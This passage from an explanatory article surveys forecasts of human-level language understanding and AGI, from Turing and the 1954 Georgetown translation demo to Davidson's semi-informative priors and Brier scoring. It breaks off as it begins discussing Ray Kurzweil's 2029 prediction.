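# Forecasts of human-level language understanding in AI and how they have turned out

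## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasts of human-level language understanding in AI predict when machines will use and interpret language as well as a person does. Scientists, inventors, technology companies and, more recently, online forecasting communities have made them since 1950. The best known is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2029. Many of the oldest forecast dates passed without machines reaching human level. Several forecasts from the late 2010s were too cautious, and machines reached the predicted level years early. However, the capable assistants that companies promised in the same years arrived late.

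Such a forecast is hard to check because nobody can observe understanding itself. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has understood a story asks questions about it and judges the answers. Social scientists call a hidden quantity like this a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. Researchers can't measure a construct directly, as they can a person's height, so they measure things that they expect to vary with it.

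In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, arguing that an answer based on the ordinary use of the words would amount to an opinion poll. Forecasters have done much the same ever since, using an observable event as a proxy for understanding. Three proxies recur: a machine passes for human in conversation, matches people's scores on a benchmark, or does the language work of an assistant or employee.

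### The three stand-ins

Turing's game is now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to convince the judge that they are the human. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, call it at its core a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a machine can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. Critics have called the test too easy, because judges are fallible, and too hard, because the machine has to keep up a lie while the human only has to be honest. The topics judges choose also matter. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% of cases and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

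The rules of the test can greatly affect the result. Some researchers let the judge talk to only one partner and ask whether it is human, so the judge has no direct comparison. Jones and Bergen report that judges in one such test took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, whereas judges in tests with both partners present caught older models more than 90% of the time. Time limits matter too. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) found that their participants needed more than five minutes, and they suspect that shorter limits may explain some of the passes other teams have reported. A forecast that AI "will pass the Turing test" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the rules.

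A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (say, multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that represents it (school word problems) and a metric (the share of answers that exactly match the correct one). Forecasters usually ask when a model will reach the human baseline, which is the score of a sample of people on the same tasks. For example, *SuperGLUE* (2019) has eight language tasks, chosen based on the gap between human and machine scores. Systems built on BERT, a Google language model, trailed the human baseline by nearly 20 points.

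Whether a machine has reached "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and are given the same instructions and tools as the machine. A forecast of "human level" could mean performance at the median of that sample or at its 99th percentile, which almost no one in it exceeds. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Only 32.4% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison to a human baseline, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

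Doing a job is the proxy for language understanding that comes closest to what most people want from a machine. Language work includes answering customers' calls, keeping a diary, drafting letters and summarising meetings. The machine has to complete the whole task, from request to result, in a reasonable time. Burnell and colleagues remark that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They also warn that benchmarks of separate abilities cannot replace end-to-end tests in the setting where people will use the system.

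Forecasts about jobs are also ambiguous, because the date can refer to when a machine could do the work or to when employers hand the work over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, treats these as separate stages. American factories saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity only two to four decades after they first adopted it. The lag for AI may be far shorter, since software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but a forecaster still has to say which stage the date refers to.

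Suppose a woman texts her dentist's office that she can't make her 3:30 appointment on Tuesday because she has to collect her children at three every day this week, and asks for another day. An AI system answers so warmly that she takes it for a human. If a researcher turned her message into a multiple-choice question about which times suit her, the system would correctly pick "before three". But it fails at the job, because it books her in for Thursday at 3:30 after the booking software offers the same time by default. Another system might book her in for two o'clock, but reply within half a second, in two stiff lines that no one would take for a receptionist's.

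The second mismatch matters for scoring forecasts. When judges in Jones and Bergen's study identified the human by what that person did not know, they were often right, and the researchers conclude that a modern model has to feign ignorance to pass. An assistant gains nothing by feigning ignorance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that two good measures of the same construct should rise and fall together. When the stand-ins for language understanding diverge, at least one of them is partly measuring something else, and the same forecast can be right by one measure and wrong by another.

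### AGI and HLMI

Many forecast dates are for something broader than language. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, but definitions differ. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that people can dispute which tasks count and which humans set the standard. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it without reference to economic value, as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

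AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers and asks them to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for a lower bar, which was that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

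A date for either is a poor guide to a date for language alone, and the reason is simple arithmetic. If a definition has several parts and a system must satisfy all of them, the date of the whole is the date of the slowest part:

T(AGI) = max[T(language), T(memory), T(vision), …]

An AGI date on such a definition is the latest date by which the forecaster expects human-level language. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may think machines already have human-level language. The gap between the two dates is wider for HLMI, because "every task" includes surgery and wiring a house, and the machine must also be cheaper than the worker.

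Hendrycks and colleagues divide human cognition into ten areas worth ten points each, one of which is reading and writing. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model they tested in 2025, got all ten points for reading and writing, none for storing new long-term memories, and 57 out of 100 overall. GPT-4, from 2023, got six points for reading and writing and 27 overall. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this type of definition requires human parity in every area, so high scores in some areas cannot make up for low scores in others.

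On an older view, the two dates would coincide. In a discussion of AI competitions published by the OECD, Anthony Cohn describes problems that researchers call "AI-complete". Each is at least as hard as AI as a whole, so a solution to one could be used to solve everything else. Language understanding is the usual candidate. GPT-5's profile looks like evidence against this idea, since the model got full marks for reading and writing while lacking memory. But a defender can reply that the reading and writing tests were too shallow, and that nobody can fully understand a colleague without remembering what that colleague said last week. The scores alone do not settle the dispute, but they show that whether a forecast event has happened can depend on the stand-in chosen for it.

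### From a claim to a question with an answer

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast event has happened. A good example is Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a question on a website where volunteers make and update predictions. It counts as AGI a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
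- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

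The four must belong to one integrated system, so a developer cannot qualify by combining four specialised programs. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

Two of those four conditions concern language, and the Atari game could delay the date for years after a machine had met both. Metaculus later changed the label from AGI to "weakly general AI", which fits the criteria better. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that a question volunteers can settle needs a narrow target, which is easier to hit, so forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions. But if the target is broad, nobody can say afterwards who was right.

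A forecast also needs to state how sure the forecaster is. A bare date such as "2029" might mean "certainly by then", "more likely than not by then" or "around then". Giving a probability for each year removes this ambiguity. In July 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the retitled question, put the chance at 25% by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. The 25% date was sixteen months before the midpoint and the 75% date was three years after it, with 1.5% of the probability beyond the year 2200. A year later, the midpoint had slipped to August 2028, according to Metaculus' list of AGI questions from July 2026.

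Forecasters call such a midpoint a median forecast, a term with two meanings. For a single forecaster, it is the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance, and for a group, it is the middle answer when everyone's dates are put in order. Grace and colleagues calculate the AI Impacts figure a third way. They fit a curve to each respondent's three answers, average the curves, and take the year in which the average crosses 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 survey. Sarma and colleagues call that year a median, but it can differ from the middle respondent's 50% year. For example, if three respondents put the chance of some event by 2040 at 70%, 50% and zero, the middle respondent's 50% year is 2040, but the average chance by then is only 40%, so the averaged curve crosses 50% later.

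### Scoring

Once an event has a probability and a deadline, scoring it is easy. The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, and it is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a chatbot will handle all of one airline's rebooking calls by the end of next year. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

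Because the error is squared, she gets her best score on average by stating the probability she believes, without exaggerating or hedging. If she believes 80% and announces *q*, her expected score is 0.8(1 − *q*)² + 0.2*q*², which is lowest, at 0.16, when *q* is 0.8. A single outcome is weak evidence of her skill, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. The average over many forecasts is more informative. If only half of her 80% events happen, she averages 0.34 and would have done better to say 50% every time. A bare date has no Brier score because it carries no probability, so it can only be judged by how many years off it was.

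Many writers use "optimistic" and "pessimistic" for the direction of a forecast's error, which causes confusion because the same words describe attitudes toward AI. Grace and colleagues use "net optimists" for researchers who think good outcomes of HLMI are more likely than bad ones, whatever date they expect. Sarma and colleagues write of researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. A person who expects human-level AI in 2028 and dreads it would be optimistic about the date but pessimistic about the outcome. "Early" and "late" are clearer. An early forecast names a date before the event, and a late forecast names a date after it. Whether a prediction made in 1960 was early or late depends on the year it named.

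A forecast can't be scored until it comes due, because the formula needs an outcome. Someone in 2026 can use benchmark scores and conversation tests to argue that 2029 seems more plausible than it did in 2016, but they would be making a new estimate of the odds, not scoring the old one. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, since nobody can check whether the forecasters' probabilities are reliable until some forecasts resolve.

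A forecast that gives a probability for each year can be scored in parts as each year passes. In July 2025 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 28 December 2025. The question was still open in July 2026, which suggests a score of 0.0625 for that part of the forecast. This score is provisional because the rules date the event from the first public description of a system that later qualifies. A ruling in 2027 could in principle place the event in 2025, which would raise the score to 0.5625.

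A forecast that gives only a year can be proved too late at any time before that year, but it cannot be proved too early until the year is over. This skews any count made before the deadlines pass. If ten forecasts all name 2035 and two of the events have happened by 2026, both of the settled forecasts were too late. Someone who counted only those two would conclude that forecasters always underestimate AI, even though the other eight events might still be decades away.

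## The forecasts of 1950 to 1973 and the base rate drawn from them

The forecasts that scientists made between 1950 and the early 1970s are the easiest to score because almost all of their deadlines have passed. People often cite them to argue that AI researchers have promised human-level machines within a couple of decades ever since the 1950s, have been wrong every time, and so are probably wrong again. This argument relies on a base rate, meaning how often similar forecasts came true in the past. Calculating it requires knowing what the forecasters said and how many of their colleagues disagreed, and popular accounts are unreliable on both.

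### Turing's fifty years

In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing predicted that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program a computer to play it so well that an average judge, after five minutes of questioning, would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time. This is a lower bar than the phrase "pass the Turing test" suggests, because the forecast could come true even if judges did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

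Turing also estimated that the computer would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes), some 6,000 times the capacity of the machine then running at Manchester. Home computers had far more storage than that by 2000, but nobody had written the program. If the passes that Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 count, his forecast was about 25 years early.

In the same paragraph, Turing made a second prediction, that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He gave no criteria for judging whether this had come true, so people can still argue about it. He attached no probability to either prediction and presented both as conjectures, which he considered useful because they suggest lines of research.

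### Translation within five years

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed an audience in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It used just 250 words and six rules of grammar (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). Léon Dostert, the Georgetown scholar behind the experiment, admitted that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and take out an English one. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" computers might well be translating several languages for important practical purposes (*Christian Science Monitor*, reprinted in Hutchins, 2004). Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that IBM would design a special translating machine and have it ready in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown team expected to finish the "literary" end of the system. Both forecasts fell due between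 1957 and 1959.

Dostert extrapolated from the demonstration. He estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, or eighty times the demonstration's vocabulary with about seventeen times its rules. His team had also picked Russian because it was difficult, reasoning that a system that could translate Russian could handle anything. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1982 article in *Fortune* that called this kind of mistake the "first-step fallacy", in which people take a simple program that works as proof that they are on the way to a useful one. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cautious in 1963. He judged the translations of the day poor but perhaps good enough to convey the general idea, and he thought first-rate translation would require machines to have some notion of meaning, which "may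 take some time and significant innovation".

The US government agencies sponsoring translation research then asked a committee to evaluate it. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, had clashed with John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, at a panel discussion in 1961. McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was static and out of date, and Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the committee's 1966 report, defines machine translation as using an algorithm to turn source text into useful target text, without human translation or editing. The committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text by this definition, and that none was "in immediate prospect".

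In the covering letter to its report, the ALPAC committee (1966) hoped for research to improve the understanding of language and for better human translation with the help of machines. But Nelson (1967), covering the report for *Science*, wrote that the early enthusiasm had faded, and Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and left the public believing that machine translation was hopeless.

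Dostert's forecast was clearly too early if he meant translation that nobody has to correct. If he meant rough output in a narrow field, it is less clear that he was wrong, since Shannon described something of the kind in 1963, four years after the later of Dostert's two dates. ALPAC was right about the immediate prospect. Readers inferred for themselves from its report the much longer-range forecast that machines would never translate well.

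### Simon and Minsky

Herbert Simon, one of the first people to write AI programs, said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create. He added that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Nobody can score that forecast because it has no date. He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so the chess forecast was thirty years too early.

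Chess mattered to these forecasters because many of them thought that mastering it would explain human intelligence in general. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, according to which the young researchers believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. On that view, a program that played like a champion would have been most of the way to holding a conversation, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess.

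Simon's best-known forecast is from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", that is, by 1980. Muehlhauser read the original and found that the sentence is part of an argument about which jobs people would keep. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs with rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like HLMI.

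His doubt is only partly justified, because Simon was relying on the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can type sixty letters or clean one room, and a person can type two letters or clean half a room. The machine is better at both jobs, but in every hour it spends cleaning it could have typed sixty letters, so its owner hires the person to clean. People can therefore keep their jobs even if machines can do all of them. Simon himself said that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work, but that people would "economically" go on doing some of it. His claim was weaker than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, since the machines did not have to be cheaper than people at every task, but it still covered all work. No machine came close to meeting it by 1980.

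Marvin Minsky of MIT made a similar forecast in 1967. He was convinced that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. In 1961, aged 33, he had said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He died in 2016, but this earlier forecast could never be proved wrong because he said only "may".

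An even bolder forecast, which writers still attribute to Minsky, is probably not genuine. In a 1970 article for *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. According to accounts found by Muehlhauser, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place and that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

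It is harder to establish what Minsky expected in 1970. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981, after the failures had become clear. It would be a mistake to count the *Life* quotation among the failed forecasts, but there is also no good evidence that Minsky was cautious at the time.

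The statistician I. J. Good stated his dates more carefully than most forecasters. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 his guess was 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given in 1962.

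### What their colleagues expected

Many researchers expected human-level AI to take longer than Simon and Minsky predicted. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

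The first group named a date no later than 1992 and was early. The second group's forecast period ended in 2022. Even GPT-4, which came out a year later, fell far short of a well-educated adult on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, though some people might say that a system from 2022 qualified. By that scale, 59% of Michie's respondents were early. The other 42%, the largest of the three groups, have not been wrong yet. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were, so there are no probabilities to score. Muehlhauser knows of no comparable survey of experts until 2005.

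The survey differs sharply from the famous quotations, and so do other records from the period. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, reported in 1960 that a study group for the US Air Force expected it to be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. He allowed five years to develop a partnership between people and machines, and added that the period of partnership after that might last 10 years or 500. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day in a report for RAND. Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct and notes that AI researchers hardly answered them.

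Muehlhauser considered whether, as a careful outsider at the time, he could have told who was right. He thinks that 15 hours spent mostly with people like Simon and Minsky might well have persuaded him of their views, but that 40 hours of serious study would probably have brought him closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. He also concedes that he can't read the old arguments without hindsight.

### Ninety-five predictions

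Anecdotes like these cannot provide a base rate, because people remember the most striking ones. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) instead used a database of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level machines.

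Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster gave only a date for a machine slightly below or far above human level, he used that date unadjusted. He used his judgement to assign years to phrases such as "during this century". The resulting years refer to quite different events and reflect different degrees of confidence, but they allow a rough comparison.

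Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The most common answer was about two decades away. Of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) that it attributes to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

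They also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the joke.

The cluster of forecasts at about twenty years ahead could reflect either bias or honest judgment. Forecasters may favor such a date because it is close enough to make their work sound important and far enough off to spare them embarrassment. But someone who believes that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and never learns anything to change that number, should also say "an even chance within twenty years" every year until it arrives. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds weak evidence of the cluster and little evidence that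 a bias causes it. Good's guesses, which were 20, 16 and 24 years ahead, fit either explanation.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, so the failed ones were bound to have short horizons, however good their reasoning. Their similarity to the other predictions shows mainly that short horizons were common among all of them.

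### The spreadsheet error

The claim that experts did no better than others was based on a mistake. AI Impacts checked the published data and found no column that recorded whether a forecaster was an expert. One column recorded how the forecaster had reached the date, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions had the entry "expert authority" and 33 did not, which matched the numbers of experts and non-experts reported in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

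"Expert authority" meant that the prediction rested on an expert's word without further reasons. An AI researcher who gave a model or an argument was therefore counted among the non-experts, while a journalist who repeated an expert's opinion was counted among the experts. Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, was in the expert group, and Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was in the non-expert group. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. This overlap makes the similarity between the two groups less surprising, although the repeated names made up only a little over a tenth of the data.

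Armstrong then repeated the comparison on an edited version of the data in which AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters by occupation. In this table, AGI researchers are people who work specifically towards general intelligence.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
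| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and half of the people outside all three fields expected to wait more than 75 years. Armstrong warned that the data are extremely sparse, but he saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last.

The correction shows only that experts give different dates from other people, and nobody can say whose dates are better until more of them fall due. It does not change the finding that forecasters disagree widely, which never depended on that column. Their dates are so spread out that most must be wrong by decades. The correction also does not affect the theoretical case against expert judgement. Drawing on psychological research, Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts do well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters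 do daily, and badly when they get none. A person who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career for feedback. In a later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) reached the same low opinion of expert dates from five case studies, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field.

### Who publishes dates

A database of published predictions is not a representative sample of what people believe. Muehlhauser points out that most early papers on AI contained no forecast of when machines would reach human level. Researchers who thought the goal was two centuries away may have had less reason to write one than those who thought it was ten years away.

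Muehlhauser also looked at who the forecasters were, in a version of the database with 65 individual predictions. The earliest AI scientists made 5 of them. Another 18 came from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s or corresponded with people on those lists. A further 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for 46 of the 65 predictions, or about 70%. The people who compiled the list had links to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews, so they may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

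For 1971 to 1992, after the first failures, the database has only three predictions, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Those years included the commercial boom of the early 1980s, when companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement then was about useful products and had little to do with human-level AI. Older researchers had learned not to predict dates. At a panel in 1984 they warned younger colleagues that inflated expectations could bring on an "AI winter", a phrase they introduced.

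AI Impacts has tried to estimate the size of these distortions. People who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, and AI Impacts guesses that this makes the median date about two decades earlier in the groups most affected. It attributes less than another decade to people publishing early dates and keeping quiet about late ones. These estimates rest on little data, but they suggest that anyone who wants to know what a field expects should ask all its members, as Michie did and as AI Impacts and others have done since 2016.

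Almost all the famous dated forecasts from before 1973 failed, but two things weaken that record as evidence against later forecasts. The people who made the early forecasts were the ones most likely to predict too early a date, so their failures are little evidence about forecasters in general. The early forecasts were also not independent. Simon, Minsky and their circle talked to each other and shared the belief that a few general principles, visible in chess, would explain all intelligence. When that belief turned out to be wrong, their forecasts failed together. Five failures with one cause provide little more evidence than one would about forecasts that rest on different reasoning.

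### Counting years instead of forecasts

Another approach ignores predictions and counts how long people have been trying. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

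He started from a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then takes the share of successes in the total. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5. For AGI, the real observations are all failures, so after *n* failed years the chance of success in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2).

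Applied to AGI, the rule starts with too high a probability. It gives a chance of 1/2 before any real observations, so by that rule the scientists at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson instead let the chance in the first year be any number *f*. Setting *f* = 1/300 is equivalent to imagining one success and 299 failures before the work began. Each real year without AGI adds another failure, so after *n* such years the chance for the next year is 1/(1/*f* + *n*).

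To get the chance for several years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them. Most of the terms cancel out, which leaves

chance of success in the next *m* years = 1 − (1/*f* − 1 + *n*) / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

If the count starts in 1956 and 2026 is counted as another failure, *n* is 71. For the three years 2027 to 2029, *m* is 3. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of success in those years is 1 − 370/373, or about 0.8%. With Laplace's *f* = 1/2, it is 1 − 72/75, or 4%. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points.

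| Chance in the first year (*f*) | Chance within the first 100 years | Yearly chance after 71 failures | Chance in 2027 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 1/73 | 4.0% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 1/121 | 2.4% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 1/171 | 1.7% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1/371 | 0.8% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1/1071 | 0.3% |

The third column shows that seventy years of failure should greatly lower your estimate of the chance of AGI if you started at 1/2 a year. If you started at 1/300, they should lower it only to 1/371, since you expected a long wait anyway. Davidson concluded that the failures alone can't justify a very low estimate for the coming decades, which has to come mainly from a belief that AGI was always going to take centuries.

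He chose 1/300 as his central value by comparing AGI with other kinds of project. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had pursued and achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and then allowed for the fields that failed, which such a list leaves out. He also compared AGI with well-known mathematical conjectures, each of which has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year while it remains open. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

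A calendar year is also a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. When Davidson counted each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead used increases in the computing power behind the largest systems, it rose to 15%. His overall estimate, which also allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. The 0.8% for 2027 to 2029 uses calendar years alone and would be higher on either of the other measures.

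### How much weight the figure deserves

None of the formula's three inputs describes what AI systems can do. In 2026 it gives 0.8% whether the best program still translates 250 words of Russian with six rules or programs write essays and pass professional exams, because in either case researchers have failed to build AGI for 71 years. Counting computing power instead of years would give different results if the computers were bigger in one case, but it would still leave out what they had achieved.

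Davidson himself listed this as a weakness. In 2021 he thought it made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. The same omission can now make such estimates too low. GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, which is a good reason to go above a figure that leaves this out.

Some critics reject the method altogether. One reader of Epoch AI's explanation, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), objected that no clear "first trial" at building AGI ever took place, so its probability is meaningless and the result useless. The explanation itself grants that the assumption of a constant yearly chance is dubious and that the choice of comparisons largely determines the answer. Davidson defends the method by arguing that nobody has to take the trials literally. Choosing *f* = 1/300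 amounts to saying that a serious research field had a 25% chance of reaching this goal in its first hundred years, and people can have sensible opinions about that. This answers the objection about first trials, but the opinions remain as subjective as before.

A better argument for the method is that evidence of progress has misled forecasters before, including Simon and Dostert. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled finding the MIT laboratory in a state of "explosive growth" in 1974, but a few years later the problems looked harder and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations. Someone who had started from a low prior and raised it cautiously would have made better forecasts than all of these enthusiasts. The reply is that evidence differs in quality. Dostert extrapolated from a handful of sentences in a vocabulary his own team had chosen, while forecasters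 today can look at scores on broad tests that other people wrote and that humans have also taken. If such tests measure the right thing, the old failures are a poor guide to how far the new evidence can be trusted.

The two sides can be compared using odds. A 0.8% chance is odds of about 1 to 123. Suppose someone judges that the progress seen by 2026 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by the end of 2029 as in a world where it does not. She multiplies the odds by ten and gets a chance of about 7.5%. Starting from Laplace's 4%, she would get 29%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and most of the disagreement is about what it should be. People who see recent systems as another first step would put it near one, while others would put it in the hundreds, which is large enough that the prior hardly matters.

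The calculation is harder to set up for language alone, because it requires an unbroken run of failures and forecasters can disagree about whether that run has ended. A forecaster who accepts GPT-5's full marks for reading and writing as a sign of human-level language understanding would say it has, leaving nothing to estimate. One who wants to see a machine do a receptionist's whole job would say the run continues.

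## Ray Kurzweil's 2029 date and his record on earlier dates

Around 1980 the inventor Ray Kurzweil started collecting figures on how fast computers were improving. He had concluded that most inventions fail because they arrive too early or too late, even when they work. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that he wanted to design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. This work led to a series of books with hundreds of dated predictions, so others can check his record in far more detail than Turing's or Simon's.

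### From a fifty-year range to a single year

In the same essay, Kurzweil calls a passed Turing test by 2029 one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". His first account of the test gave a much vaguer date. Kurzweil, in *Passing the Turing Test*, a few pages of *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), argued that no single day would mark the event and described four levels:

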